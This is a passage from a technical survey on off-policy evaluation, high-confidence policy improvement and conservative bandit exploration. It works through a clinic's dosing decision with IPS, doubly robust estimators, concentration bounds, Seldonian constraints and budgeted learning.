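Once the clinic has chosen its constraint, it can often use past records to test a new policy before treating anyone under it. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes it as a natural gate before deployment. The clinic first confirms that its log records the probability of each action and covers what the new policy would do. It then estimates the policy's value, computes a lower bound on that value, and deploys the policy only if the bound is above the baseline.

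Suppose the clinic has the records of 1,000 patients. A computer assigned each patient the new dose with probability 0.1 and the standard dose otherwise. Of the 100 patients who received the new dose, 65 recovered. The clinic is considering a policy that gives everyone the new dose, and the policy's recovery rate must exceed 0.50.

### What the log has to contain

Each record needs the context, the action, the outcomes and the propensity, which is the probability with which the logging policy chose that action. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) calls a log with exact propensities "perfect logging" and notes that complex systems such as web search rarely achieve it. It is safest to save the propensity when the policy makes the decision. If the logging policy was learning and changed over time, each record needs the propensity from the version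 that made that decision.

The log must also have coverage. Write $\pi_0$ for the logging policy and $\pi$ for the new one. Wherever $\pi(a\mid x)>0$, the log needs $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$. A tiny probability satisfies this condition but is of little practical use, as the weights

$$w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

make clear. The 100 patients on the new dose have weight $1/0.1=10$ and the other 900 have weight 0. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which is 100 here. With a logging probability of 0.01 it would have been about 10.

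The weights can also be used to check the log. They average about 1 when the propensities are correct and coverage is full, so an average far from 1 means that at least one of these conditions fails.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_0$ turns this into an average over the logged data:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,r(x,a)\Big].$$

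The inverse propensity score (IPS) estimator replaces the right-hand side with a sample average, $\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_i w_i r_i$. For the clinic, the estimate is $10\times65/1000=0.65$. The estimator needs no model of how patients respond, and it is unbiased if the propensities are right and the coverage condition holds.

The weakness of the IPS estimate is its high variance. Each of the clinic's 1,000 weighted outcomes is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.078. A plain average of the 100 patients on the new dose has a standard error of 0.048. The difference arises because the number of patients who get the new dose is random. If 110 patients had received it and the same 65 percent had recovered, the IPS estimate would have been 0.715.

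Weighted importance sampling removes this error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, so the estimate can never exceed the largest observed reward. But the terms then all share a random denominator, and *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) suggests that this dependence is why few researchers have proved guarantees for the method. Another remedy is clipping, which caps the weights at some level $M$. This lowers the variance but biases the estimated reward downward.

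### The doubly robust estimator

The direct method fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ of the expected reward and averages its predictions for the actions that the new policy would take. Its variance is low, but any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted data to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

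Let $\Delta=\hat r-r$ be the model's error and let $\varrho$ be the true propensity divided by the recorded one. The first term overstates the reward by $\Delta$, and the correction subtracts $\varrho\Delta$ on average. What remains is a bias of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(1-\varrho)\,\Delta\big].$$

The bias is zero if either the model or the propensities are exact. If the recorded propensities are off by 30 percent and the model by 0.10, the bias is only 0.03.

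The variance falls as well. When all patients are alike, the variance formula of Dudík and colleagues reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}})=\frac1n\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{p}+\frac{1-p}{p}\,\Delta^2\right],$$

where $p=0.1$ is the probability of the new dose. IPS is the special case in which the model predicts zero for everyone, so that $\Delta^2=r^2$. Taking 0.65 as the true rate, a model that predicts it exactly brings the standard error down from 0.078 to 0.048. A poor model that predicts 0.50 still brings it down to 0.050. The 0.048 is also the floor set by the efficiency bound in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which applies to estimators that do not assume a correct parametric model.

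Dudík and colleagues compared the methods on nine public classification data sets, which they turned into bandit problems by hiding the outcomes of all but one action. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, while the direct method had a much larger bias. The doubly robust estimator had a smaller overall error than IPS. Their analysis requires the model to be fitted on data not used for the evaluation.

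The correction is still needed when the model predicts well. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives two examples in which the direct method exaggerates a policy's gains by an arbitrarily large amount. In both, assignment was random, the model predicted held-out data accurately, and the models for learning and evaluation were trained on separate halves of the data. Splitting the data does not help because both models can have the same bias. For example, regularization can pull both models' estimates for a small, badly affected group toward the overall average, and the learned policy then treats people for whom both models overestimate the benefit.

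### Putting a lower bound on the estimate

An estimate of 0.65 could be a lucky draw from a dose that is no better than the standard one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore proposed computing a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value. The simplest uses the normal distribution. At 95 percent confidence it is

$$0.65-1.645\times0.078\approx0.52,$$

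which clears the baseline of 0.50. It assumes that the average of the weighted outcomes is close to normally distributed and that the sample gives a good estimate of their spread. Both are reasonable with 65 recoveries among 100 patients. They fail when a few rare records have enormous weights, since a sample that happens to miss those records underestimates the spread.

Hoeffding's inequality makes neither assumption. For independent outcomes between 0 and $b$, *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in the form

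$$V\ \ge\ \hat V-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta .$$

The largest weighted outcome is 10, so the bound is $0.65-0.387\approx0.26$, and the dose fails because this is below 0.50. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest standard deviation possible for outcomes between 0 and 10, which is 5, but the actual standard deviation is about 2.5. At the same recovery rate, the clinic would need about 6,700 logged patients for the bound to exceed 0.50.

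Bounds that use the observed variance do better. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses one that truncates the weighted outcomes at a level $c$; with $c=10$ it gives the clinic 0.35. The paper compares its bounds on simulated data with a heavy upper tail, similar to that of weighted outcomes. The truncated bound made no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size. A $t$-test, which also relies on normality, had an error rate below the permitted 5 percent in small samples and close to it in large ones. A bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate the spread of the average, stayed near 5 percent throughout. Neither the $t$-test nor the bootstrap guarantees this rate for every distribution.

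A tighter bound comes from Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*. Written for rewards, it is

$$V\ \ge\ \frac1\lambda\left[\exp\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln(1+\lambda w_i r_i)-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)-1\right],$$

for any $\lambda>0$ fixed before looking at the outcomes. The logarithm dampens the large weights. At $\lambda=0.04$ the clinic gets 0.48, which narrowly fails.

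The bound follows from Markov's inequality. Since $w_i r_i$ has mean $V$, each ratio $(1+\lambda w_i r_i)/(1+\lambda V)$ has mean 1, and so does the product of all $n$ ratios. The product is also nonnegative, so it reaches 20 with probability at most 5 percent. The bound is the value of $V$ at which the product equals 20.

The product behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the true recovery rate is higher than some claimed value. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to profit, so a large profit is evidence against it. The best fixed bet against the claim that the new dose cures only 50 percent would have turned 1 into 8.8 on the clinic's data, short of the required 20. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) averages over several bet sizes, so nobody has to guess a good one, and notes that the resulting bound is often tighter for skewed weighted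 data. *STaR-Bets* (2025) designs its bets for a sample of fixed size, where betting methods built for continuous monitoring give wider intervals than necessary.

These general methods do not use the fact that every patient in the clinic's case had the same chance of getting the new dose. The 100 who got it are therefore a random sample of all patients, and their outcomes need no weights. With 65 recoveries in 100, an exact binomial lower bound on the recovery rate is 0.56. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the same outcomes, with a range of 1 instead of 10, gives 0.53. This shortcut does not work when propensities differ across contexts.

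| Method | Lower bound | Logged patients needed to clear 0.50 | Assumption beyond independent patients and correct propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, range 10 | 0.26 | 6,700 | Known largest weight |
| Truncated bound, $c=10$ | 0.35 | 3,000 | Truncation level chosen without the test data |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda=0.04$ | 0.48 | 1,400 (with $\lambda$ tuned to that size) | $\lambda$ chosen without the test data |
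| IPS, normal | 0.52 | 730 | Average close to normal |
| Exact binomial | 0.56 | 400 | Same propensity for every patient |
| Doubly robust, normal | 0.57 | 270 | Average close to normal; accurate outcome model from other data |

The same records therefore pass or fail depending on the method, and the clinic must choose one before it sees the outcomes. Trying all six and reporting the highest result would make the stated error rate invalid. A failed test means only that the evidence is too weak, not that the standard dose is better.

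All six bounds are on the average outcome across patients. In *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2025) instead construct intervals meant to contain an individual patient's outcome under the new policy. These intervals would suit a graded measure such as the clinic's blood marker.

### High-confidence policy improvement

So far the clinic has tested one policy that it chose in advance. Usually a clinic also uses the data to choose which policy to test, and a policy chosen because it looks good on some data tends to pass a test on the same data.

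Thomas and colleagues avoid this by using one fifth of the records to select a candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it once. The algorithm uses the smaller part to choose the policy with the best predicted performance among those predicted to pass the test. It predicts whether a policy will pass by estimating the lower bound that the larger part would produce. It then computes the candidate's bound once on the larger part and returns either the policy or the message "No Solution Found".

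With little data, the search tends to find policies that have high estimates but fail the test. The algorithm can reduce this problem by considering only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, since policies close to the logging policy have smaller weights. If half of the 900 patients on the standard dose recovered, a policy that assigns the doses by coin toss has an estimated recovery rate of 0.575, which is lower than the estimate for always giving the new dose. But its largest weight is only 5, so its Hoeffding bound is higher, at 0.38 instead of 0.26.

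In a standard simulated control task, the truncated bound led to improved policies after 900 recorded runs, or 400 with the mixtures. The bootstrap could confirm improvements after as few as 50 runs in some experiments. The error rate was below 0.6 percent in every experiment, against a permitted 5 percent, so even the approximate tests were conservative on these problems. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) follows the same plan. It learns a lower bound from the operating data of a flexible-route transit service, maximizes it, and certifies whether to deploy the resulting policy by comparing it with a baseline.

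### Seldonian tests for cost and fairness

A test on reward alone would pass a dose that cures more people and also injures more of them. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the two-part procedure to any harm that the user can measure. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and an algorithm $\mathcal A$ trained on data $D$ has to satisfy

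$$\Pr\big(g(\mathcal A(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta .$$

For the clinic, $g$ is the adverse-event rate minus 0.10. If 6 of the 100 patients on the new dose had adverse events, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 0.115. The dose therefore fails the cost test, and the algorithm returns no solution even if the dose passes the reward test. The dose would have passed the cost test with 4 events or fewer. Each test can use the full 5 percent error rate because the clinic deploys the dose only if it passes both.

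In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before a meal, a conventional algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, although its reward function penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements after one to five months of data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same kind of test to language models.

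The 5 percent in the guarantee is the chance that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy when it runs on a new data set. The share of unacceptable policies among those it returns can be much higher. For example, if 90 of 100 candidate doses are useless, and the test passes 5 percent of the useless doses and 80 percent of the good ones, about 4.5 useless doses and 8 good ones will pass. More than a third of the approved doses would be useless.

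Metevier and colleagues brought the framework to contextual bandits in 2019 with RobinHood, an algorithm that lets the user define the fairness constraint. The clinic might require recovery rates for women and men to differ by at most 0.05 under the new policy. If 39 of 60 women and 26 of 40 men recovered on the new dose, 65 percent in each group, a normal bound could certify only that the gap is below 0.16. Certifying 0.05 at the same observed rates would take about 1,000 patients on the new dose, or 10,000 in the log. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's high-probability guarantee and black-box search make it hard to scale to large, high-dimensional data, and that it may give up a lot of performance for fairness.

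### Choosing a policy by its lower bound

The search for a candidate has its own trap. Policies that differ greatly from the logging policy have the noisiest estimates, so the policy with the highest estimate is often one with a lucky error. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, add a penalty for noise. Their learner chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min(M,w_i)\,r_i\;-\;\eta\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}},$$

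where $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the clipped, weighted rewards and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. On several classification problems with multiple labels, this produced substantially better policies than existing methods.

The objective has the same form as a lower bound that Swaminathan and Joachims prove for all policies in a class simultaneously. The bound is too loose to certify the clinic's dose. With $M=10$, 1,000 patients and only one policy in the class, its error terms add up to about 1.6, more than the range of the recovery rate. In practice the designer tunes $\eta$ on validation data, and the chosen policy still needs a separate test.

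Counterfactual risk minimization is an example of offline pessimism, which ranks policies by the worst value compatible with the data. Suppose that a lower bound $L$ holds for all candidates simultaneously, and let $\hat\pi$ be the candidate with the highest $L$. For any other candidate $\pi$,

$$V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ L(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ L(\pi)\ =\ V(\pi)-\big[V(\pi)-L(\pi)\big].$$

The chosen policy's value therefore falls below $V(\pi)$ by at most $V(\pi) - L(\pi)$. If the log covers one good policy well, this difference is small for that policy, and the chosen policy does nearly as well, however poorly the log covers the rest. Ranking by the plain estimate lacks this guarantee, because a single badly covered candidate with an inflated estimate can rank first.

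Sakhi and colleagues use logarithmic smoothing as the pessimistic score and prove that their bound is tighter than competing bounds. Their learning guarantee applies to data gathered in a single batch. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to a learner that retrains on all past data whenever a new batch arrives. Wan and colleagues' pessimistic method for risk measures such as CVaR uses a new inequality for the whole distribution of outcomes, which holds even when the weights have no upper limit. The method does not require the log to cover every action well.

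### Using the test data more than once

A team whose candidate policy fails will want to adjust it and test again. Each test has a 5 percent chance of passing a bad policy, and these chances add up. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally gave $2\delta$ as the upper limit on the total chance over $k$ tests, each at level $\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this limit to $k\delta$. At the 5 percent level, the limit reaches 100 percent after 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything.

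The usual fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of candidates. With two candidates, the error rate for each test is 2.5 percent, and the clinic's normal bound falls from 0.52 to $0.65-1.96\times0.078\approx0.497$, just below the baseline. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applied this correction to a short list of candidates and kept the error rate at or below 5 percent in more than 2,000 simulated repetitions.

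The correction is valid only if the list of candidates is complete before the test. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which tests rules for clinical actions, fixes its set of candidates before any safety outcomes are examined. It then divides the permitted error among all candidates and safety groups, so the designer can pick any candidate that passes. A designer who adds a candidate after seeing a failure needs a new argument for the guarantee.

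Splitting the data and correcting for a long list of candidate policies both waste information when effects are small. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) selects and tests policies on the same full data set. Its selection procedure is stable, meaning that it limits how much the choice of policy depends on the data, an idea borrowed from differential privacy. This also limits how much chance patterns can influence the choice, and corrected confidence bounds account for the remaining influence. The method guarantees several outcomes together, such as limiting the cost of text messages while raising customer retention. On real data from a company's text messages, it detected acceptable policies up to four times as often as standard approaches.

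Another approach is to consider the later significance test when choosing candidate policies. Bastani (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, describes the trade-off between a policy's estimated gain and its chance of passing that test, and lets the decision-maker choose a balance between them. A policy with a slightly smaller but better supported gain may be the better candidate.

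### Wrong propensities, hidden confounding and untried actions

Every bound above assumes that the logged propensities are correct. Suppose the computer actually assigned the new dose with probability 0.13, but the log recorded 0.10. If the dose cures 50 percent of patients, the IPS estimate would average 0.65, and adding patients would tighten the bounds around this wrong value. The clinic could detect the error by checking the average weight, which would be 1.3 when it should be close to 1. Errors in opposite directions in two groups can cancel in the overall average, so the clinic should repeat the check within each group.

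If the log has no propensities, the clinic can estimate them by modelling which patients got which dose, and the doubly robust estimator offers some protection against mistakes in that model. This approach does not work if doctors chose the dose by a fixed rule. For example, if they gave the new dose to everyone under 40 and to nobody else, the clinic cannot use the log to compare patients of the same age with and without the new dose.

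Hidden confounding is harder to detect. Dudík and colleagues assume that the choice of action depends only on the recorded context and history, and that the reward depends only on the recorded context and the action. Suppose instead that doctors chose the doses. Half of the patients are robust and recover at a rate of 0.80 on either dose, and half are frail and recover at a rate of 0.20. The doctors can see who is frail, but the records do not show it. The doctors give the new dose to 15 percent of robust patients and 5 percent of frail ones. On average, 10 percent of patients get the new dose and 65 percent of those recover, exactly as in the clinic's log, although the new dose has no advantage. The weights still average 1, so checking them would not reveal the problem, and neither would collecting a larger log. Random assignment by computer prevents this confounding because a random draw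 cannot depend on anything the records leave out.

Actions that the logging policy never tried cause errors that can make a new policy look better or worse than it is, depending on the outcome measured. The new dose from the earlier example causes adverse events in 2 percent of patients without liver disease and in 50 percent of the tenth who have it. If the log contains no patient with liver disease on that dose, the IPS estimator counts zero for them. This is cautious for recoveries, because it makes the new dose look worse than it is, but dangerous for adverse events, because it makes the dose look safer. The estimated adverse event rate for giving everyone the new dose is 0.018, when the true rate is 0.068. Swaminathan and Joachims describe the same problem in learning, where a policy that avoids all the logged actions gets a perfect score if the outcome is a positive loss.

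They rescale the outcome so that missing data count as the worst case. The clinic can estimate the rate of treatment without an adverse event, $0.9\times0.98=0.882$, and subtract it from 1 to get a worst-case adverse-event rate of 0.118. This exceeds the limit of 0.10, so the policy fails until the clinic has data on patients with liver disease or excludes them from the new dose.

Even a log with none of these faults covers only the patients who visited the clinic during data collection. The standard tests assume that later patients will resemble them. Distributionally robust versions of the estimators relax this assumption.

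## Exploring while limiting cumulative loss or cost

The clinic cannot learn from its log how well a dose works if nobody has received it. It eventually has to try the dose on patients, and it can contain the harm by capping the total reward lost or the total cost. The clinic may then take a risk with one patient if it has been careful enough with others.

### Earning the right to explore

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the limit on lost reward for bandits without contexts. Its example is a company that suspects its website could earn more but cannot afford to let revenue fall more than 10 percent below the current level at any time. A standard bandit algorithm could easily break this limit in its early rounds.

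Their solution is to track the learner's credit, meaning its total expected reward so far minus $(1-\alpha)$ times what the baseline would have earned. With a baseline reward of 0.50 and $\alpha=0.1$, the clinic needs an average of 0.45 recoveries per patient. Each patient on the standard dose adds 0.05 to the credit. A patient on the new dose could use up 0.45, because in the worst case the new dose cures nobody. The clinic can therefore first try the new dose in round 10, after nine patients on the standard dose, when the guaranteed total of $9\times0.50=4.5$ equals the required $10\times0.45$. If the worst-case estimate is still 0 after that trial, the second has to wait until round 20.

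A simpler plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to save all the credit in advance. Suppose a standard algorithm is guaranteed to lose at most 100 recoveries over the whole run. The clinic could treat $100/0.05=2{,}000$ patients with the standard dose and then let the algorithm explore freely. But if the new dose cures 60 percent, the clinic loses 200 recoveries among those 2,000 patients alone.

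Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, Conservative UCB, explores as soon as it has enough credit and returns to the baseline when credit runs short. With $K$ alternatives to a baseline of reward $\mu_0$, its regret is of order

$$\sqrt{KT}+\frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

ignoring logarithms. BudgetFirst instead multiplies the $\sqrt{KT}$ by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 for the clinic. The added term is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm meeting the constraint has regret of at least this order in some problem, even if the constraint applies only at the end of the run.

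### Conservative Linear UCB

Kazerouni and colleagues extended the idea to contexts with Conservative Linear UCB. In each round, the algorithm finds the optimistic action $a'_t$, the one that the ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule would choose. It then computes the lowest total reward that the confidence set allows if it plays this action. Let $F$ be the earlier rounds in which it fell back on the baseline and $O$ the earlier rounds in which it played the optimistic action. It plays $a'_t$ if

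$$\sum_{i\in F}r(x_i,b_i)+\min_{\theta\in\mathcal C_t}\theta^\top\Big(\phi(x_t,a'_t)+\sum_{i\in O}\phi_i\Big)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t}r(x_i,b_i),$$

and the baseline action $b_t$ otherwise. The baseline's rewards are known, so only the optimistic rounds need a worst case. The minimum uses one parameter vector for all of those rounds together, and the algorithm recomputes it whenever new data arrive. A trial that looked expensive when the clinic made it may therefore look cheap later. As long as the confidence sets contain the true parameter, which they do with probability at least $1-\delta$, the constraint holds in every round.

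If the clinic uses the confidence interval from its first example and the observed recovery rate on the new dose stays at 0.60, the worst-case rate remains at 0 for the first 18 trials. The clinic therefore tries the new dose on one patient in ten and reaches its 19th trial at patient 190. The worst-case rate then starts to rise, and the clinic runs trials more often. By about patient 325 it has given the standard dose 240 times, and from then on it gives everyone the new dose. The worst-case rate is still only 0.31 at that point, but the saved credit covers the difference.

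If the new dose cures only 30 percent of patients, the clinic drops it after about 175 trials, when the optimistic estimate of its cure rate falls below 50 percent. Conservative Linear UCB spreads those trials over about 1,400 patients. The unconstrained rule would give the new dose to the first 175 patients. About 52 of them would recover, compared with about 87 on the standard dose.

### Why the fallback rounds stop

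Consider the last round in which the algorithm falls back on the baseline. Let $n$ be the number of fallback rounds before it and $m$ the number of optimistic rounds, counting the action that has just failed the check. Write $r_b$ for the lowest reward of the baseline in any round and $\Delta$ for the smallest gap between the baseline and the best action. Because the check failed, Kazerouni and colleagues can show that

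$$\alpha r_b\,n\ \le\ -(\Delta+\alpha r_b)\,m+C\,d\sqrt m\,\log m$$

for some constant $C$. The left side is the credit saved in fallback rounds. On the right, each optimistic round contributes at least $\Delta+\alpha r_b$ of credit, apart from estimation error, since an optimistic action's upper estimate is never below the reward of the best action. The last term bounds the total estimation error, which grows only like $\sqrt m$.

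For small $m$ the error dominates, but for large $m$ the linear term wins and the right side becomes negative. Its maximum is of order $d^2/(\Delta+\alpha r_b)$, so, up to logarithms that do not involve $T$,

$$n\ \lesssim\ \frac{d^2}{\alpha r_b\,(\Delta+\alpha r_b)} .$$

The number of fallback rounds is therefore bounded by a constant, however long the algorithm runs. (The theorem as printed omits the factor $\alpha r_b$ that its proof contains.)

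A stricter limit quickly increases the number of fallback rounds. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.05 raises the clinic's number from 240 to about 580. A poor baseline reduces the number, because the alternatives also earn credit. If the new dose cured 80 percent of patients, about 100 fallback rounds would be enough, but each would lose more recoveries, and the total loss would be about 30 recoveries instead of 24.

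The theorem's constants are far too large for planning. They give an upper limit of more than 2 million fallback rounds for the clinic, whereas the direct calculation gives 240. Simulations are a better guide to practice. Kazerouni and colleagues ran 40,000 rounds with 100 actions and used the tenth-best action as the baseline. Their algorithm followed the baseline at first, and its regret then approached that of the unconstrained rule, which happened sooner when $\alpha$ was larger. It never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained rule often broke it in the first 1,000 rounds.

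### Making the check less cautious

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the regret from being conservative comes from loose estimates of the constraint. In simulations, a version of Conservative UCB that could evaluate the constraint exactly had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB.

Their first change concerns past rounds. The learner has already observed the rewards of those rounds, so it can add them up and subtract an allowance for luck. After $m$ optimistic rounds with noise of size $\sigma$, the allowance is

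$$\sigma\sqrt{2m\log(3m^2/\delta)}+\tfrac23\log(3m^2/\delta).$$

The new check's deduction does not depend on the number of features, unlike the radius of the confidence set. For the clinic, it is about 32 recoveries after 85 trials. The confidence set used by Kazerouni and colleagues requires a deduction of about 22 with one unknown rate, but as much as 49 with ten features. The new check is therefore better for models with many features and can be worse for very simple ones.

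Their second change is that if the optimistic action fails the check, the learner takes the most optimistic action that passes, rather than going straight to the baseline. Suppose the clinic also has an intermediate dose, with a recovery rate between 0.46 and 0.62. The clinic can give this dose even with no credit, since its worst case is above 0.45. It also learns something from the outcome, whereas it would have learned nothing from giving another patient the standard dose.

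Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 bandit problems with ten actions and reported the one in which their method helped least. In that problem, the new allowance alone cut regret by 43 percent, the new choice of action alone by 12 percent, and the two together by more than 51 percent. In linear problems with 100 features, the smallest improvement was 38 percent, and nearly all of it came from the choice of action. On real ratings of jokes, where the learner had to learn a new user's taste, regret was less than half that of Conservative Linear UCB. Their proof gives a regret bound of the same order as before, so the evidence for an improvement is mainly experimental.

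They also considered a manager who checks performance only at fixed intervals. The learner can then count the credit that the baseline would earn before the next checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 100 patients, the clinic could give the new dose to the first ten patients and the standard dose to the other 90, which guarantees 45 recoveries. As checkpoints become rarer, regret falls and the trials bunch together.

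### When the baseline's reward is unknown

Most of these methods assume that the operator knows the baseline's reward. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022), which covers a learner that knows only the context's probability distribution, justifies this assumption by arguing that operators usually have plenty of data from the baseline. However, those data may contain little information about other actions.

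When the baseline's reward is uncertain, Kazerouni and colleagues compare the lowest plausible reward the learner has earned with the highest plausible reward the baseline would have earned. Regret still grows at the same rate, but the added term now depends on $1/(\alpha r_b)^2$, so a large gap no longer reduces it. For the clinic, this factor is 400, compared with 133 when the baseline's reward is known.

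Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, points out that separate bounds can charge the learner twice for the same uncertainty. Suppose that the clinic knew only that the standard dose cures between 45 and 55 percent. With separate bounds, the standard dose fails a comparison with itself, because $0.45-0.9\times0.55=-0.045$. The true difference is a tenth of the recovery rate, which is at least 0.045. Cheng avoids the error by bounding the difference directly. With $z=\phi(x,a)-(1-\alpha)\phi(x,b)$, the lower bound is

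$$z^\top\hat\theta_t-\rho_t\|z\|_{V_t^{-1}},$$

in which any uncertainty common to both actions largely cancels.

Cheng tested the idea in simulations with $\alpha=0.05$, 20 past observations and 200 new rounds. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the learner fell back on the baseline. A "fixed" bound keeps the value it had when the learner chose the action, while an "updated" bound uses the latest data for all past rounds.

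| Method | Past data on varied actions | Past data on the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, fixed | 88.2 | 94.1 |
| Separate bounds, updated | 81.1 | 80.0 |
| Joint bound, fixed | 19.4 | 91.8 |
| Joint bound, updated | 0.5 | 12.1 |

If the past data cover only the baseline, the joint bound helps little unless the learner also updates it. Such data leave the other actions uncertain, and a fixed bound keeps restricting the learner because of that early uncertainty, even after it has collected more data. All four versions met the constraint in every run, while an unconstrained learner with baseline-only data broke it in 16.4 percent of runs. The simulations used a correct linear model, so they don't test the joint bound when the model is wrong.

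Cheng also lets the operator set a reserve, an explicit permitted shortfall. With a reserve of 2.25 recoveries, the clinic could give the new dose to its first five patients. The reserve weakens the constraint by that amount but adds no evidence that the dose is safe.

### Nonlinear models and realized rewards

Neural networks have no simple confidence ellipsoid. Conservative SquareCB works with losses instead of rewards and keeps the total loss below $(1+\alpha)$ times the baseline's. It sums the losses that a regression model predicts and adds a margin for the model's accumulated prediction error. It chooses actions by inverse-gap weighting, which favours those with a low predicted loss. With wide enough neural networks, the bound on the number of fallback rounds grows like $\log T$ instead of staying constant. On six public classification data sets, turned into bandit problems of 5,000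 rounds, the algorithm had lower regret than a conservative linear one. However, the theoretical margin is so wide that, at $\delta=0.05$, it exceeds the largest possible total loss until the algorithm has made nearly 1,400 trials. Until then, the clinic could explore more by assuming that every trial fails.

All these methods constrain only expected reward, so bad luck can still take the actual total below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the rewards actually received, for applications in health care and investment. It assumes that the baseline gives a known, constant reward. The clinic's baseline doesn't meet this condition, because the first patient on the standard dose has an even chance of not recovering, which would put the clinic below its limit after one round.

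### Budgets and the price of cost

Learning under a total budget is called bandits with knapsacks. The learner maximizes total reward while keeping its use of one or more resources within a budget $B$ over $T$ rounds. The best plan is often a mixture of actions. Suppose the clinic allows 50 adverse events per 1,000 patients, and the new dose cures 60 percent but causes adverse events in 20 percent. Giving it to all 1,000 would cause 200 events. The standard dose causes 40 per 1,000, so the clinic can give the new dose to about 62 patients and the standard dose to the rest.

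Primal-dual methods find such a mixture by putting a price $\lambda$ on cost. In each round, the learner chooses the action with the highest estimated value of $r(x,a)-\lambda_t\,c(x,a)$. This is the primal step. In the dual step it adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\Big\{0,\ \lambda_t+\eta\Big(c_t-\frac BT\Big)\Big\},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost just observed and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=0.1$ and an allowance of $B/T=0.05$ per round, one adverse event raises the price by $0.1\times0.95=0.095$. A round without one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 such rounds to offset one event, so the price holds steady when 1 patient in 20 has an adverse event.

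Assume for simplicity that the clinic already knows both doses' rates. The new dose scores higher when $0.60-0.20\lambda>0.50-0.04\lambda$, or $\lambda<0.625$. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, everyone gets the new dose at first, and $\lambda$ rises by 0.015 per patient on average until it reaches 0.625 after about 42 patients. From then on, $\lambda$ stays near 0.625 and about 6 percent of patients get the new dose.

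The update also limits how far total cost can exceed the budget. Each event above the allowance raises the price by $\eta$, so the excess is at most the final price divided by $\eta$. Here that is $0.625/0.1$, or about 6 events, for a total of about 56. Doubling the step size would halve the excess, but a single event would then raise the price by 0.19, and the clinic's choices would depend more on chance.

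### Guarantees for budgeted learners

*Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (Agrawal and Devanur, 2015) combines this pricing with linear models, but updates the price by mirror descent. Its algorithm is optimistic about both reward and cost, so it uses the lowest cost that the confidence set allows. Underestimating cost doesn't make the algorithm exceed the budget, because it stops when the budget is spent. It can stop because the model includes a do-nothing option with no cost. The clinic has no such option. If its first 600 patients used up the budget of 50 events, it would still have to treat the other 400, and even the standard dose would cause about 16 more events.

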